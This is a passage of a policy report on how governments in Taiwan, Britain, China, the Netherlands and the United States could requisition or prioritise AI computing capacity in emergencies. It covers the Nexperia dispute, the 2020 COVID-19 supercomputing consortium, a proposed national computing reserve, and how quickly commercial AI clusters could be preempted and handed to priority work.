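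A Taiwanese mobilisation order could cover TSMC, because the company's most important factories are in Taiwan. The Taiwanese government, rather than the US government, would therefore have the first legal claim on most of the world's new accelerators. It might keep the factories running to sustain allied support, or divert their electricity, engineers and gas to defence. Foreign buyers' contracts with TSMC would give them no power over that choice.

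### Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Damage to welfare includes disruption to supplies of money or energy, to communications or to health services. A large cyberattack would easily qualify, but a shortage of accelerators would qualify only if it caused one of these harms.

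The monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if there is no time for that. They are allowed only if the need is urgent and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including requisition property "with or without compensation". Ministers could use them to requisition a data centre in Slough, though human rights law would make it risky to do so without paying. The regulations cannot ban strikes. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

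Ministers have preferred other routes. In 2020 they fought the pandemic with public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. In April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner was preparing to shut its blast furnaces, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers direct the company. A British government that urgently needed compute would probably also pass a new law. Parliament can pass an Act almost as fast as ministers can make emergency regulations, and an Act would be harder to challenge in court.

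### China

Chinese law gives officials the broadest formal power over private property. If the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on full or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. Officials may then requisition civilian resources, and every organisation and individual must comply, including foreign companies' subsidiaries in China.

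The law exempts homes, household necessities and the property of institutions such as kindergartens and hospitals from requisition, but it has no exemption for data centres. The state must return what it requisitions and pay for damage or loss. The law also allows special controls over telecommunications, information networks and energy, so an order could cover a computing centre, its connections and its power supply together.

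The Chinese government can direct much of the country's compute without emergency powers. In 2022 it launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, choosing eight regional hubs and ten clusters for new data centres and encouraging operators to move work to places with cheaper land and power. State-owned telecom companies run many of the sites. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

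In an emergency, officials would probably start by instructing these state-owned and state-funded operators, and would use the mobilisation law only for private companies, if at all. They would have much less compute available than American officials, but could reassign it with less negotiation than any other government discussed here.

### Nexperia: the order and China's response

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought it in 2018. Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. A plant in Dongguan, China, accounted for about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

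The United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if its chief executive, Wingtech's owner Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in post, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September the US extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm.

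On 30 September the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. In a letter of 14 October, he told parliament that he had not been instructed by any other country or consulted one (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

The Act lets a minister give orders to anyone who holds goods, if the minister judges this necessary to keep the goods available. The original text tied the power to war, the danger of war and related exceptional circumstances (Staatsblad, 1952). The current wording allows orders "in preparation for emergencies", and members of the lower house of parliament asked the minister in written questions which emergency he had in mind (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

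He was trying to prevent a future shortage. He said that Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group. In a second letter to parliament, on 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs added that there had been plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites once the transfer was far enough along. These are the government's allegations, and the court inquiry into possible mismanagement had not produced a public verdict by mid-November 2026.

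The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for up to a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister could also block or reverse company decisions, while ordinary production continued. The ministry described its role as supervision and rejected reports that it had taken over the company.

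A separate case gave the Dutch side firmer control. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to open an inquiry into how the company was run. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares with an administrator. The government says it had no part in the decision, although it joined the proceedings to explain its order.

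The Chinese government responded on 4 October, four days after the Dutch order and eight days before it became public, by requiring export licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Licensing was slow and uncertain, and customers soon ran out of chips. Honda halted production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that Nissan cut output at two factories.

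On 1 November the US and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, under which companies could apply for exemptions. After talks with Chinese officials, Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, so the suspension did not return the company to Wingtech, although some headlines claimed it did. Nexperia still has to tell the ministry when it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

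### A company in two halves

Exports resumed, but the company had already begun to split. The Chinese unit said the Dutch head office had stopped sending it wafers, and the head office said the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Just Auto reported that the chamber found the split had severely disrupted the production chain and put customer deliveries at risk.

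Each half of Nexperia has since tried to replace the other. By September 2026 the Chinese unit had found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global. The head office is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials the Dutch court appointed to run Nexperia say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries.

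The two sides are also fighting in court. In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. Wingtech has asked the same court to give it all of Nexperia's shares for nothing unless the Dutch investigation stops. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw that claim and to stop obstructing the company. Most of the Chamber's orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

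The officials may now sound out investors about a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech claims that they proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to divide Nexperia, but it is already divided in practice.

The Dutch order was lawful on its face and took effect at once, but it governed the head office, the patents and the contracts, while the finished chips were in Dongguan, where managers answered to Chinese courts and officials. China could also apply pressure faster, because blocking the last step of production can stop deliveries within days, whereas withholding wafers has no effect until the packaging plant has used up its stock. Control of Nvidia's head office would likewise not guarantee delivery of its accelerators, because other companies finish them abroad.

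The Dutch intervention may still have achieved part of its aim. Nexperia's European wafer factories remain open, and in November 2025 the ministry reported no further sign of the company conduct that had worried it. It is hard to judge how much of this is due to the order, because the court suspended Zhang soon afterwards and the court's measures have lasted far longer than the order.

An earlier case involving the same company went more smoothly. In November 2022 the British government used an investment-screening law to make Nexperia sell at least 86% of a chip plant in Newport, Wales, and a year later Nexperia agreed to sell the plant to Vishay, an American company. The whole plant was in Britain, so the Chinese government could not stop the sale by preventing goods from leaving a factory. A working data centre is more like the Newport plant than the Dongguan one, because its government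 can reach the building, the machines and the power connection.

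## Has a government ever called up computing power in an emergency?

The clearest case is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the US government helped to set up in March 2020. It gave researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial clouds, whose owners took part voluntarily and without payment. In 2021 officials published a plan for a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, but it has not got much further than a pilot office.

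### Launched in a week

When the pandemic reached the United States, several organisations separately offered computing help. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, opened its supercomputers to coronavirus researchers on 5 March. Google offered $20 million in cloud credits, and the Energy Department was organising access to its own laboratories.

On 11 and 12 March IBM started looking for a way to combine these efforts, according to *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an account by the people who ran the consortium. Over the following weekend IBM consulted the Energy Department's national laboratories, which operated the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. On 17 March Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, took the plan to Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer. President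 Trump announced the consortium on 22 March and its website opened the next day. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later.

The organisers could move this fast because they used an existing system. The NSF already funded XSEDE, a project that shared out time on academic supercomputers and handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Officials contacted its director, John Towns, on 19 March, and three days later his team had a submission and review process ready for the consortium.

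The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and the Energy Department's laboratories. Their systems had a combined capacity of over 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Within several months the consortium had 43 members, some in Japan, South Korea and Europe, with over 600 petaflops and more than 50,000 GPUs. These figures describe the size of the members' systems, not how much computing time they donated.

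The consortium was small by the standards of today's AI industry. Even if each of its GPUs had matched an Nvidia H100, which none did, they would have made up about 0.3% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

### How a request reached a machine

Researchers submitted proposals through the XSEDE website. Volunteer scientists judged each one on its likely benefit to the pandemic response, the soundness of its method, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and the amount of computing it would use. They passed the good proposals to a group of representatives from the members supplying the machines, who matched each project to a suitable computer or cloud service. Researchers could ask for one they already knew.

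The researcher then went through the host's usual approval process, the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. The hosts gave the requests priority and typically finished in a day or two, faster than the organisers had expected. Experts from the member organisations and nine affiliates, several of them software companies, helped the researchers get their programs running.

The members agreed to a simple statement of intent to provide machines and expertise free of charge, at their own risk and without liability to each other. They had no contracts with one another, which would almost certainly have taken longer to negotiate among so many agencies, universities and companies than the week the organisers had allowed themselves. Donating was also relatively easy, because taxpayers had already paid for many of the machines and each member chose what to offer.

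The consortium had no contracts to protect confidential data or intellectual property, so it could support only open research that the teams would publish. Brase and colleagues think this probably made it less useful to companies developing treatments. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme of the same year, worked with companies through paid contracts instead.

### What the projects achieved, and what they delayed

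By November 2021 the consortium had supported over 115 of more than 200 proposed projects. These projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of that year.

Some projects had practical uses. A University of Tennessee team used the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud to predict which compounds would block the virus. Laboratory tests then showed that three already approved drugs made live virus less infectious, and two of the team's compounds went into clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate air flow through a ventilator shared between patients, and applied for emergency authorisation to use the method. A team in San Diego forecast demand for hospital beds in several counties, and California's health department published the model on its website.

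Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the consortium's near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects involving patients had the most direct route to saving lives, but they did less well than laboratory science. Medical teams had less experience of supercomputers, privacy rules restricted patient data, and the consortium had weak links to hospitals and emergency responders. The organisers wished they had involved the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) much earlier. This criticism is credible because the organisers had reason to present their own project favourably.

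It is much harder to judge whether the computing time was well spent. The organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to XSEDE's accounting system, so they lacked data on how much computing time the projects used. The number of projects is a poor measure, because one may need a thousand times as much computing as another. Some teams would probably have found machines without the consortium, since the NSF and the Energy Department were helping coronavirus researchers before it existed.

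This help delayed other research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the White House blueprint for a permanent scheme, says that diverting machines and staff put other science and engineering projects on hold, and warns of possible harm to the country's long-term competitiveness. It does not say how many projects were delayed or for how long, so nobody can weigh the delays against the benefits.

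### The plan for a permanent reserve

The blueprint's proposed reserve would be a coalition of government agencies, universities, companies and non-profit organisations that agreed in advance to supply machines, software, data and experts in a crisis. It would not keep a stock of idle computers. The plan covers hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires, chemical spills and pandemics. It would also cover cybersecurity and defence, which the consortium could not support because it was limited to open research.

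A programme office would run the reserve. Before a crisis it would recruit suppliers, sign agreements with them and with agencies such as FEMA, and hold at least one exercise a year. It would also write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. When an event met the criteria, the office would start the approval process, and a separate federal body would decide whether to activate the reserve. The office could also request activation in an unforeseen crisis. Once the reserve was active, the office would review proposals and match them to machines much as the consortium had done, but it would also record how much computing each project used.

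The agreements would cover payment, an issue the consortium had avoided. The blueprint suggests that the government pay for federally funded computing centres to have about 20% more capacity than they otherwise would, so an agency that spent $100 million a year on computing would need another $20 million. The centres would use the extra machines for ordinary work in normal times, but in an emergency they would have to hand over much more than this extra capacity. The office and a shared software platform would each cost about $2 million a year. For commercial clouds, the blueprint suggests only that officials explore ways to reimburse the providers.

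The blueprint compares the reserve to the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews can support the armed forces in wartime, and to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft for military use. The comparison works well for the agreements and exercises but less well for the legal powers, because the law that lets the government requisition ships has no equivalent for computers. A cloud company that broke its promise to the reserve would face whatever penalties its contract contained, unless officials used the Defense Production Act.

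When the White House asked for comments on the idea of a reserve, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that members should not be able to opt out if their machines matched a need. It also pointed out that the emergency might disable some of the reserve. Only seven organisations and individuals responded, and none of the largest cloud companies sent its own response, so the blueprint is least reliable on what those companies would accept.

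### A gas leak and a volcano

The government later set up a pilot office for the reserve within NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. On 21 August 2024 a research institute working for NITRD gathered 20 experts in Washington to discuss how the reserve might work. They came from the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, FEMA and other agencies, as well as national laboratories and two universities. No company took part, because the organisers wanted to start with the government's own computing centres.

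*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the two scenarios. In the first, a huge amount of liquefied natural gas leaked into Chesapeake Bay. In the second, Mount Rainier erupted in Washington State, and participants considered what agencies would need one week and six months later. They listed available resources, likely users, ways to rank requests and the legal authority each agency would need. The exercise was a structured discussion, and nobody tested whether a computer could switch to new users in time.

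The first finding was that the reserve had no settled purpose. Participants accepted in principle that it could respond to hurricanes and pandemics, but they could not say how large a disaster should be before it stepped in. FEMA had over a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, more than the reserve could respond to. No one had decided either whether it should support only research, such as predicting an eruption's effect on the climate, or also operational work, such as planning evacuation routes. Operational work would need much faster answers.

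The second finding was about the long periods between emergencies, when participants thought the reserve could keep a list of machines, data and contacts, help agencies write agreements with one another, and explain to emergency managers what advanced computing could do for them.

The third finding was that missing legal authority was a major obstacle. People could solve complicated technical problems between agencies fairly quickly with enough effort, but getting permission to share resources could take months even in a crisis, and might require a new law or an order from the president.

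The participants' notes describe ordinary barriers. NASA would need emergency authority to let people outside its systems use its computers. The Defense Department could admit only users with security clearances. Some computing centres would have to change their governing documents to make emergency response part of their mission, and others lacked the authority to move urgent work ahead of existing users. One participant proposed to "nationalize resources" in the week after the eruption, and listed shipping, transit and compute.

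Most of these barriers apply to machines that the government owns or funds. A rated order to a cloud company would avoid many of them, since the company already rents machines to outsiders. Officials might find it legally easier to order compute from Amazon than to borrow it from NASA. The exercise did not test this because it involved no cloud company, but participants listed the Defense Production Act among the powers that might help.

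### What became of the reserve

Cohen and Patel recommended regular exercises and talks with companies. Staff from Google, Microsoft and IBM then attended a two-day workshop in March 2025 on using computers to make decisions in emergencies. The report of the DECIDE Workshop (2025) found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve, so the reserve did not yet exist as a working organisation. The report called for two exercises a year and a new body to coordinate the effort, but dealt mainly with research into forecasting and decision-making. It did not settle how a company would supply compute or what the government would pay for it.

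NITRD has listed a programme manager for the pilot office, but the only activities it lists for the office are the 2024 exercise and the 2025 workshop. All of the office's members are government bodies. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, does not mention the reserve in its account of federal work on high-performance computing. Unfamiliarity with the idea is unlikely to be the reason, since Kratsios, who backed the consortium in 2020, now chairs the council. The pilot office may still be working, but five years after the blueprint there is little sign that the reserve could respond to an emergency.

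A peacetime programme has made more progress. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing, data and AI models, some of them from private partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), the NSF awarded $35 million over five years in September 2026 for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego center will run with a centre in Texas.

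Both centres contributed to the 2020 consortium. In another pandemic, officials could use NAIRR as they used XSEDE, to receive requests and match them to machines. This would save them from building a new system. But NAIRR's partners joined to support research, so asking them to displace paying customers would probably require a new agreement.

### Would it work for commercial AI data centres?

The administrative lessons carry over best. A government sharing out accelerator-hours would need to receive requests, rank them, find machines and open accounts. The consortium showed that a small group could do this within days if most of the system already existed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hosted projects alongside the national laboratories, so the method also worked with commercial clouds, at least for modest amounts of donated computing.

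The consortium's experience is a poor guide to how companies would respond to a much larger request. In 2020 a member could earn goodwill by offering a small part of its capacity while carrying on with its business. Another pandemic might need no more than that. But in a war over Taiwan, the government might want a large share of a company's accelerators for years, when the company could not replace them and its customers would pay the most for them. Few companies would donate on those terms, so the government would have to pay or compel them.

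The work would also be different. The consortium's researchers published their results and mostly knew how to use a supercomputer. After a large cyberattack, defenders would be handling secret information about weaknesses in banks and hospitals, and they would need a developer's best models as well as its machines. The consortium's rules excluded confidential work, so its record doesn't show how quickly a company could set up secure access for outsiders. Moving AI workloads between data centres also raises technical problems.

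The people who lose computing time would also be different. In 2020 many of them were scientists using publicly funded machines, and their experiments were delayed. In a commercial data centre they would be customers with contracts, such as a start-up training its only model or a hospital running software on rented servers. Section 707 could protect the cloud company from liability if it was complying with a rated order, but not if it was donating computing time voluntarily.

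## How quickly could existing AI data centres be turned over to priority work?

The speed depends mostly on what the government asks for. Within minutes, a company could give officials access to a model that is already running, and within an hour or so it could free a few thousand scattered accelerators. A connected cluster of 20,000 accelerators would probably take days to put to useful work, and secret work or a change of chip type would take longer. These estimates are based on how operators stop and restart their own jobs, because no government is known to have taken over a commercial AI cluster. The research computing donated in 2020 did not test such a takeover.

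### What happens inside the cluster

Every large cluster has a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs on which accelerators. It ranks jobs by priority and gives each team or customer a quota of machines. Schedulers usually review the queue about once a minute, according to *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which counted 32,256 job starts on one cluster in January 2026.

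If a priority job arrives and no machines are free, the scheduler stops a lower-ranked job and gives its accelerators to the new one. This is called preemption, and companies do it routinely. When users send more requests, for example, schedulers stop training jobs to make room for inference. Schedulers also lend one customer's idle quota to another and take it back when the first customer returns. A company that received a government order could probably add a new top rank for that work.

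A training job can survive preemption because it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the job's progress. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta's fleet is congested, the scheduler kills a running job, which later restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. On average, the job loses half the time between checkpoints. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each interruption wasted 4,096 GPU-hours on average, according to *Checkmate* (2025).

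A short warning avoids most of this loss. Google's advertising systems can warn a training job before preempting it, according to *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025). The job then finishes its outstanding work, saves a checkpoint and exits. Saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds on a cluster of 504 Nvidia GPUs that trained a 102-billion-parameter model, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters. The same training campaign lost an average of 0.98 hours at each of 23 abnormal stops, which came without warning, because for most of the period the operators saved only every 2.2 hours.

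Restarting takes longer than stopping. Lablup measured an average of 33 minutes to reload the checkpoint and data. Ding and colleagues report that a Meta job took 51 minutes to start from scratch, including 30 minutes of compilation, which turns the model's code into instructions tuned for the chip. *Leto* (2026) reports recovery in 88 seconds when neighbouring machines hold the checkpoint in memory, but that helps only a job that keeps most of its machines.

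Restarts can also fail. Lablup found that a third of its automatic retry sequences eventually succeeded, compared with one in eight manual recoveries. Those restarts followed faults, so restarting after a planned stop should go better. Large training runs stop often anyway. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions during the 54 days of Llama 3's main training run, or about one every three hours.

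Ding and colleagues suggest preempting jobs that have just saved a checkpoint, and letting an urgent job wait a set number of minutes for machines to come free on their own. Both changes would suit a government order. An official who asked for accelerators within the hour, instead of immediately, would destroy much less work.

### Access to a model, or a whole cluster

An official can get answers from an existing model without a dedicated cluster, because the provider's accelerators already hold the model's weights in memory and the software already works. The provider has to open an account, raise its request limit and put the official's requests ahead of others. If the provider runs short of machines, it can take some from work that can wait, such as overnight batches. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends groups of accelerators to low-priority inference and reclaims them within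 seconds.

A training job can usually stop for several minutes with little harm, but a live service may be handling requests that cannot be rerun. A provider making room for government work would therefore do best to displace batch inference first, then training, and live services last.

Defenders responding to a cyberattack could get this access on the first day if they were on good terms with the developer. The legal limits on forcing an unwilling AI company are a separate matter.

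Training a new model is different, because its accelerators exchange results at every step and one slow server holds up all the others. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers, with 60 working on the run and three spare. If the government had taken ten, the run could not have continued in the same form. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* describes software that lets a run shrink or grow as accelerators are removed or added, but an owner who had not prepared for this would have to stop the whole run.

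The new user also has to copy in a model and data, and the model is usually smaller. Lablup's checkpoints totalled about 1.3 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in under two minutes. A petabyte of satellite images would take about 22 hours on the same link, so a team with a lot of data should start copying it before the machines are free.

### An example: 20,000 accelerators for 30 days

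If the government orders 20,000 accelerators for 30 days (720 hours) from a company that has a million, the order uses 14.4 million accelerator-hours. That is 2% of the 720 million the whole fleet supplies in that time.

The table shows an invented fleet and two ways of filling the order.

| Work on the fleet | Accelerators | 20,000 scattered | 20,000 in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle or spare | 30,000 | Gives up 10,000 | No change |
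| Batch and spot jobs | 120,000 | Gives up 10,000 | No change |
| Live services | 300,000 | No change | No change |
| Reserved by customers in small blocks | 300,000 | No change | No change |
| Ten training runs of 25,000 each | 250,000 | No change | One run stops |

Scattered capacity is easy to find. The company can use 10,000 spare machines and take another 10,000 from batch work and spot customers, who pay less because they accept that they may lose their machines at short notice. Those customers lose about 8% of their supply. Companies already have tools for this. *GFS* (2025), for example, describes a scheduler that protects high-priority tasks while stopping as few spot tasks as possible. This scattered capacity could run thousands of independent jobs, such as screening drug candidates or scanning code for weaknesses.

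If the government needs its 2% of the fleet as one connected cluster, the company has to stop one of the ten training runs. That run loses all 25,000 of its accelerators for the month, or 18 million accelerator-hours, because the 5,000 that the government does not take cannot continue it at anything like the same speed. The company can rent out those 5,000 for other work. If the run belongs to a start-up that is 60 days into a 90-day job, the job will finish on day 120.

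If the run stopped without warning and checkpoints were saved every 30 minutes, the start-up would have to repeat about 6,250 accelerator-hours of work, or 0.03% of the 18 million. Better checkpointing would therefore help it little, because nearly all of its loss comes from the month without machines.

The company could move the start-up's run to another cluster, but the other nine are full, so another customer would lose its place. It could also rotate the government's job, using each of the ten clusters for three days. Each customer would then be delayed by about three days, instead of one customer being delayed by 30. That would require ten clusters with the same chips, a copy of the data at each, and nine moves without serious trouble. The risk might not be worth it for an urgent job.

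Real fleets also have much bigger clusters. Suppose a single training run filled a site of 200,000 accelerators, about the size of Colossus 1. If the run could shrink, the owner could give up 20,000 accelerators and keep training at about 90% of the original speed. If it could not, a 2% order for those 20,000 accelerators could stop all 200,000.

### What slows the handover

The example treats all accelerators as interchangeable, but a program tuned for Nvidia's GPUs will not run well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips without conversion, which could take weeks for a complicated training program. Moving to a newer chip from the same maker can also cause problems. Lablup reports that some tools for compiling models did not yet support Nvidia's B200 when engineers moved to it. The government would do best to ask for the type of chip its team already uses, even if another company has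 more machines free.

The network matters as much as the chips. Accelerators at one site may sit on separate networks, and companies often build inference clusters with slower links between servers than training needs. Problems tend to appear only at full size. On the cluster Lablup describes, a measure of training speed fell by 22% when the run grew from 16 servers to 60, and engineers had to retune the software to recover it. A storage bottleneck that did not show up in tests on two to four servers took five organisations to diagnose. A separate data-loading fault made the run take more than eight hours to start. A government team moving into a cluster 40 times larger would probably spend its first days on problems like these, with help from the owner's engineers.

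Secret work needs approved buildings and networks, and staff with security clearance, so it cannot go into an ordinary commercial data centre. Some cloud companies already have suitable sites. Oracle runs ten cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers, some of them approved for top-secret work, according to ExecutiveGov. Amazon launched a cloud for contractors' classified work in June 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). But these sites are only part of each company's business, so a classified job could need just 2% of a company's total computing capacity and still be too large for its approved sites.

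A cloud company may rent a building and then rent all the machines inside it to an AI developer. The developer then decides which jobs run, and the cloud company may be able to see only that the machines are busy. Even within Meta, the scheduler had no information on how far each job had got, according to Ding and colleagues. If the government sent its order to the cloud company, the company might have to switch the machines off without saving anything. Officials would have to find out beforehand who controls the scheduler at each large site.

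Rated orders have no force abroad, so US officials could not rely on an American company's data centres in Ireland or Japan. Those sites could still help if the company moved customers there to free machines in the United States. That would suit batch work, but rules on where patient records may be stored could prevent a hospital from moving.

Customers with reserved-capacity contracts pay for a fixed number of accelerators over months or years, whether or not they use them. Much of the large, connected capacity is probably under such contracts. Some of it is idle at any moment. Lablup cites an analysis of Microsoft's clusters that found median GPU use of about 52%. But idle time often comes in short gaps on scattered machines, which suits small jobs but not a month-long training run. During stable training, GPU use on Lablup's cluster stayed above 99%.

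Hospitals are the most worrying customers to displace. Most of their records and booking systems run on ordinary processors, which an order for accelerators would not affect, but the order could disrupt AI tools that read scans or write up consultations. A hospital often buys these tools from a small software company that rents the accelerators, so the cloud provider sees only the software company's account. A provider that chose whom to displace by contract size could easily cut off a hospital's tools by mistake. Asking customers in advance to declare any medical or emergency use would reduce this risk, although some would exaggerate.

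### What the Pentagon has arranged

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Defense Department to have priority access to cloud providers and other computing services so that it could keep using them in wartime, according to Breaking Defense. An agreement granting this access could settle in advance which cluster the military would get, whose work would be displaced and what the company would be paid.

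The agreements announced since then mostly concern access to models. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department said that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services would deploy their AI systems on its classified networks. It gave no financial terms, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). *Tech giants Microsoft, Amazon hand Pentagon more control over AI systems* (Manson) reports that Oracle joined soon afterwards. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", a condition on what the military may do with their systems. Neither account mentions a reserved number of accelerators or a right to displace other customers.

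The deals should still save time in an emergency, because the models will already be on networks where cleared staff can use them. But the Pentagon left out Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. If the government suddenly needed Claude on its defence networks, it would have to settle that dispute first, however quickly it could free up computing capacity.

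Dedicated machines are a more reliable source of compute, and the government may soon have many more of them. Amazon and Nvidia plan to supply federal "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). That is five times the order in the example. If federal agencies control these machines, they could reassign them without displacing commercial customers, but they would have to interrupt their own work.

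The Pentagon also buys cloud services through a $9 billion framework contract held by four hyperscalers, and plans to open its successor to more companies, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). A framework contract sets prices and terms in advance, so officials can place an order without negotiating from scratch. Such a contract may also strengthen a rated order because, as Baker notes, the Defense Production Act clearly gives priority to work under existing contracts but is less clear about whether companies must accept new ones.

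No rated order for cloud compute appears to be public, but one could exist, since few of the Defense Department's many rated orders attract attention.

### Proposals to put the government first

Claiming priority in cloud computing, as Baker suggests, would be the government's most direct way to obtain machines that are already running. According to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*, an essay critical of the data-centre boom, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in 2024. It recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, with a DX rating. That rating would give the programme the same priority as the country's most urgent weapons projects, but would not produce any more accelerators for them to share.

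A rated order works best when the machines exist, the government's team is ready and the only obstacle is the queue. In most of the cases above, other obstacles would take longer to overcome. Even with an order, someone must still convert software, clear staff and copy data, and the company must still work out which customers can safely wait. Officials could decide that themselves under the Act's allocation power, but Baker found that the executive branch appeared not to have used that power since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for military use. Nobody now in government has experience of using it to share out an industry's output.

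*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, proposes that the government own the machines. Dodge argues that the president could declare GPUs essential to national defence and buy them under Title III of the Act, using Title I to move the government's order ahead of other buyers' and paying from the Act's fund. A federal agency would run the machines as a public cloud, at first mainly for the government and later perhaps for researchers and the public. Dodge mainly wants to weaken the hold of a few companies on AI infrastructure, so emergency use would be a side benefit.

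Dodge acknowledges that the purchases could displace important private buyers. He cites a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and warned that defence orders for scarce chips might come at the expense of "a manufacturer of lifesaving medical equipment". He also expects the GPU shortage to ease as new factories open, which would weaken the case for using Title I.

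The proposal is also expensive for a short emergency. Dodge puts the price of an H100 at up to $30,000, so 20,000 of them would cost up to $600 million before paying for a building, power or staff. A complete data centre for them would cost about $900 million on IFP's figures, more than the Act's fund can carry over from one year to the next. Renting the same number for 30 days at the owner's cost would cost about $19 million, based on IFP's figures for capital and electricity. Even at several times that price, renting would be far cheaper unless the government had work for the machines for most of their useful lives.

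Buying chips would also be slow, because the government would have to wait for delivery and then spend weeks or months turning them into a working cluster. A public cloud would help only in emergencies that came after it was running. Officials could then interrupt its ordinary users under rules they had set themselves, an advantage over commercial fleets, where nearly every accelerator already has a paying customer.

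In August 2026 the White House removed data centres and cloud services from its list of critical technologies, according to CNews' *Белый дом вычеркнул ЦОДы из списка критически важных технологий США* (2026), a Russian trade report based on coverage by Tom's Hardware. Agencies consult the list when they award funding and screen foreign investment. CNews links the change to a policy of spending federal money where it adds to private investment instead of competing with it. A president could still declare GPUs essential under the Act, because the Act's definition does not depend on the list, but Dodge's proposal now has less support in official policy than when he wrote it.

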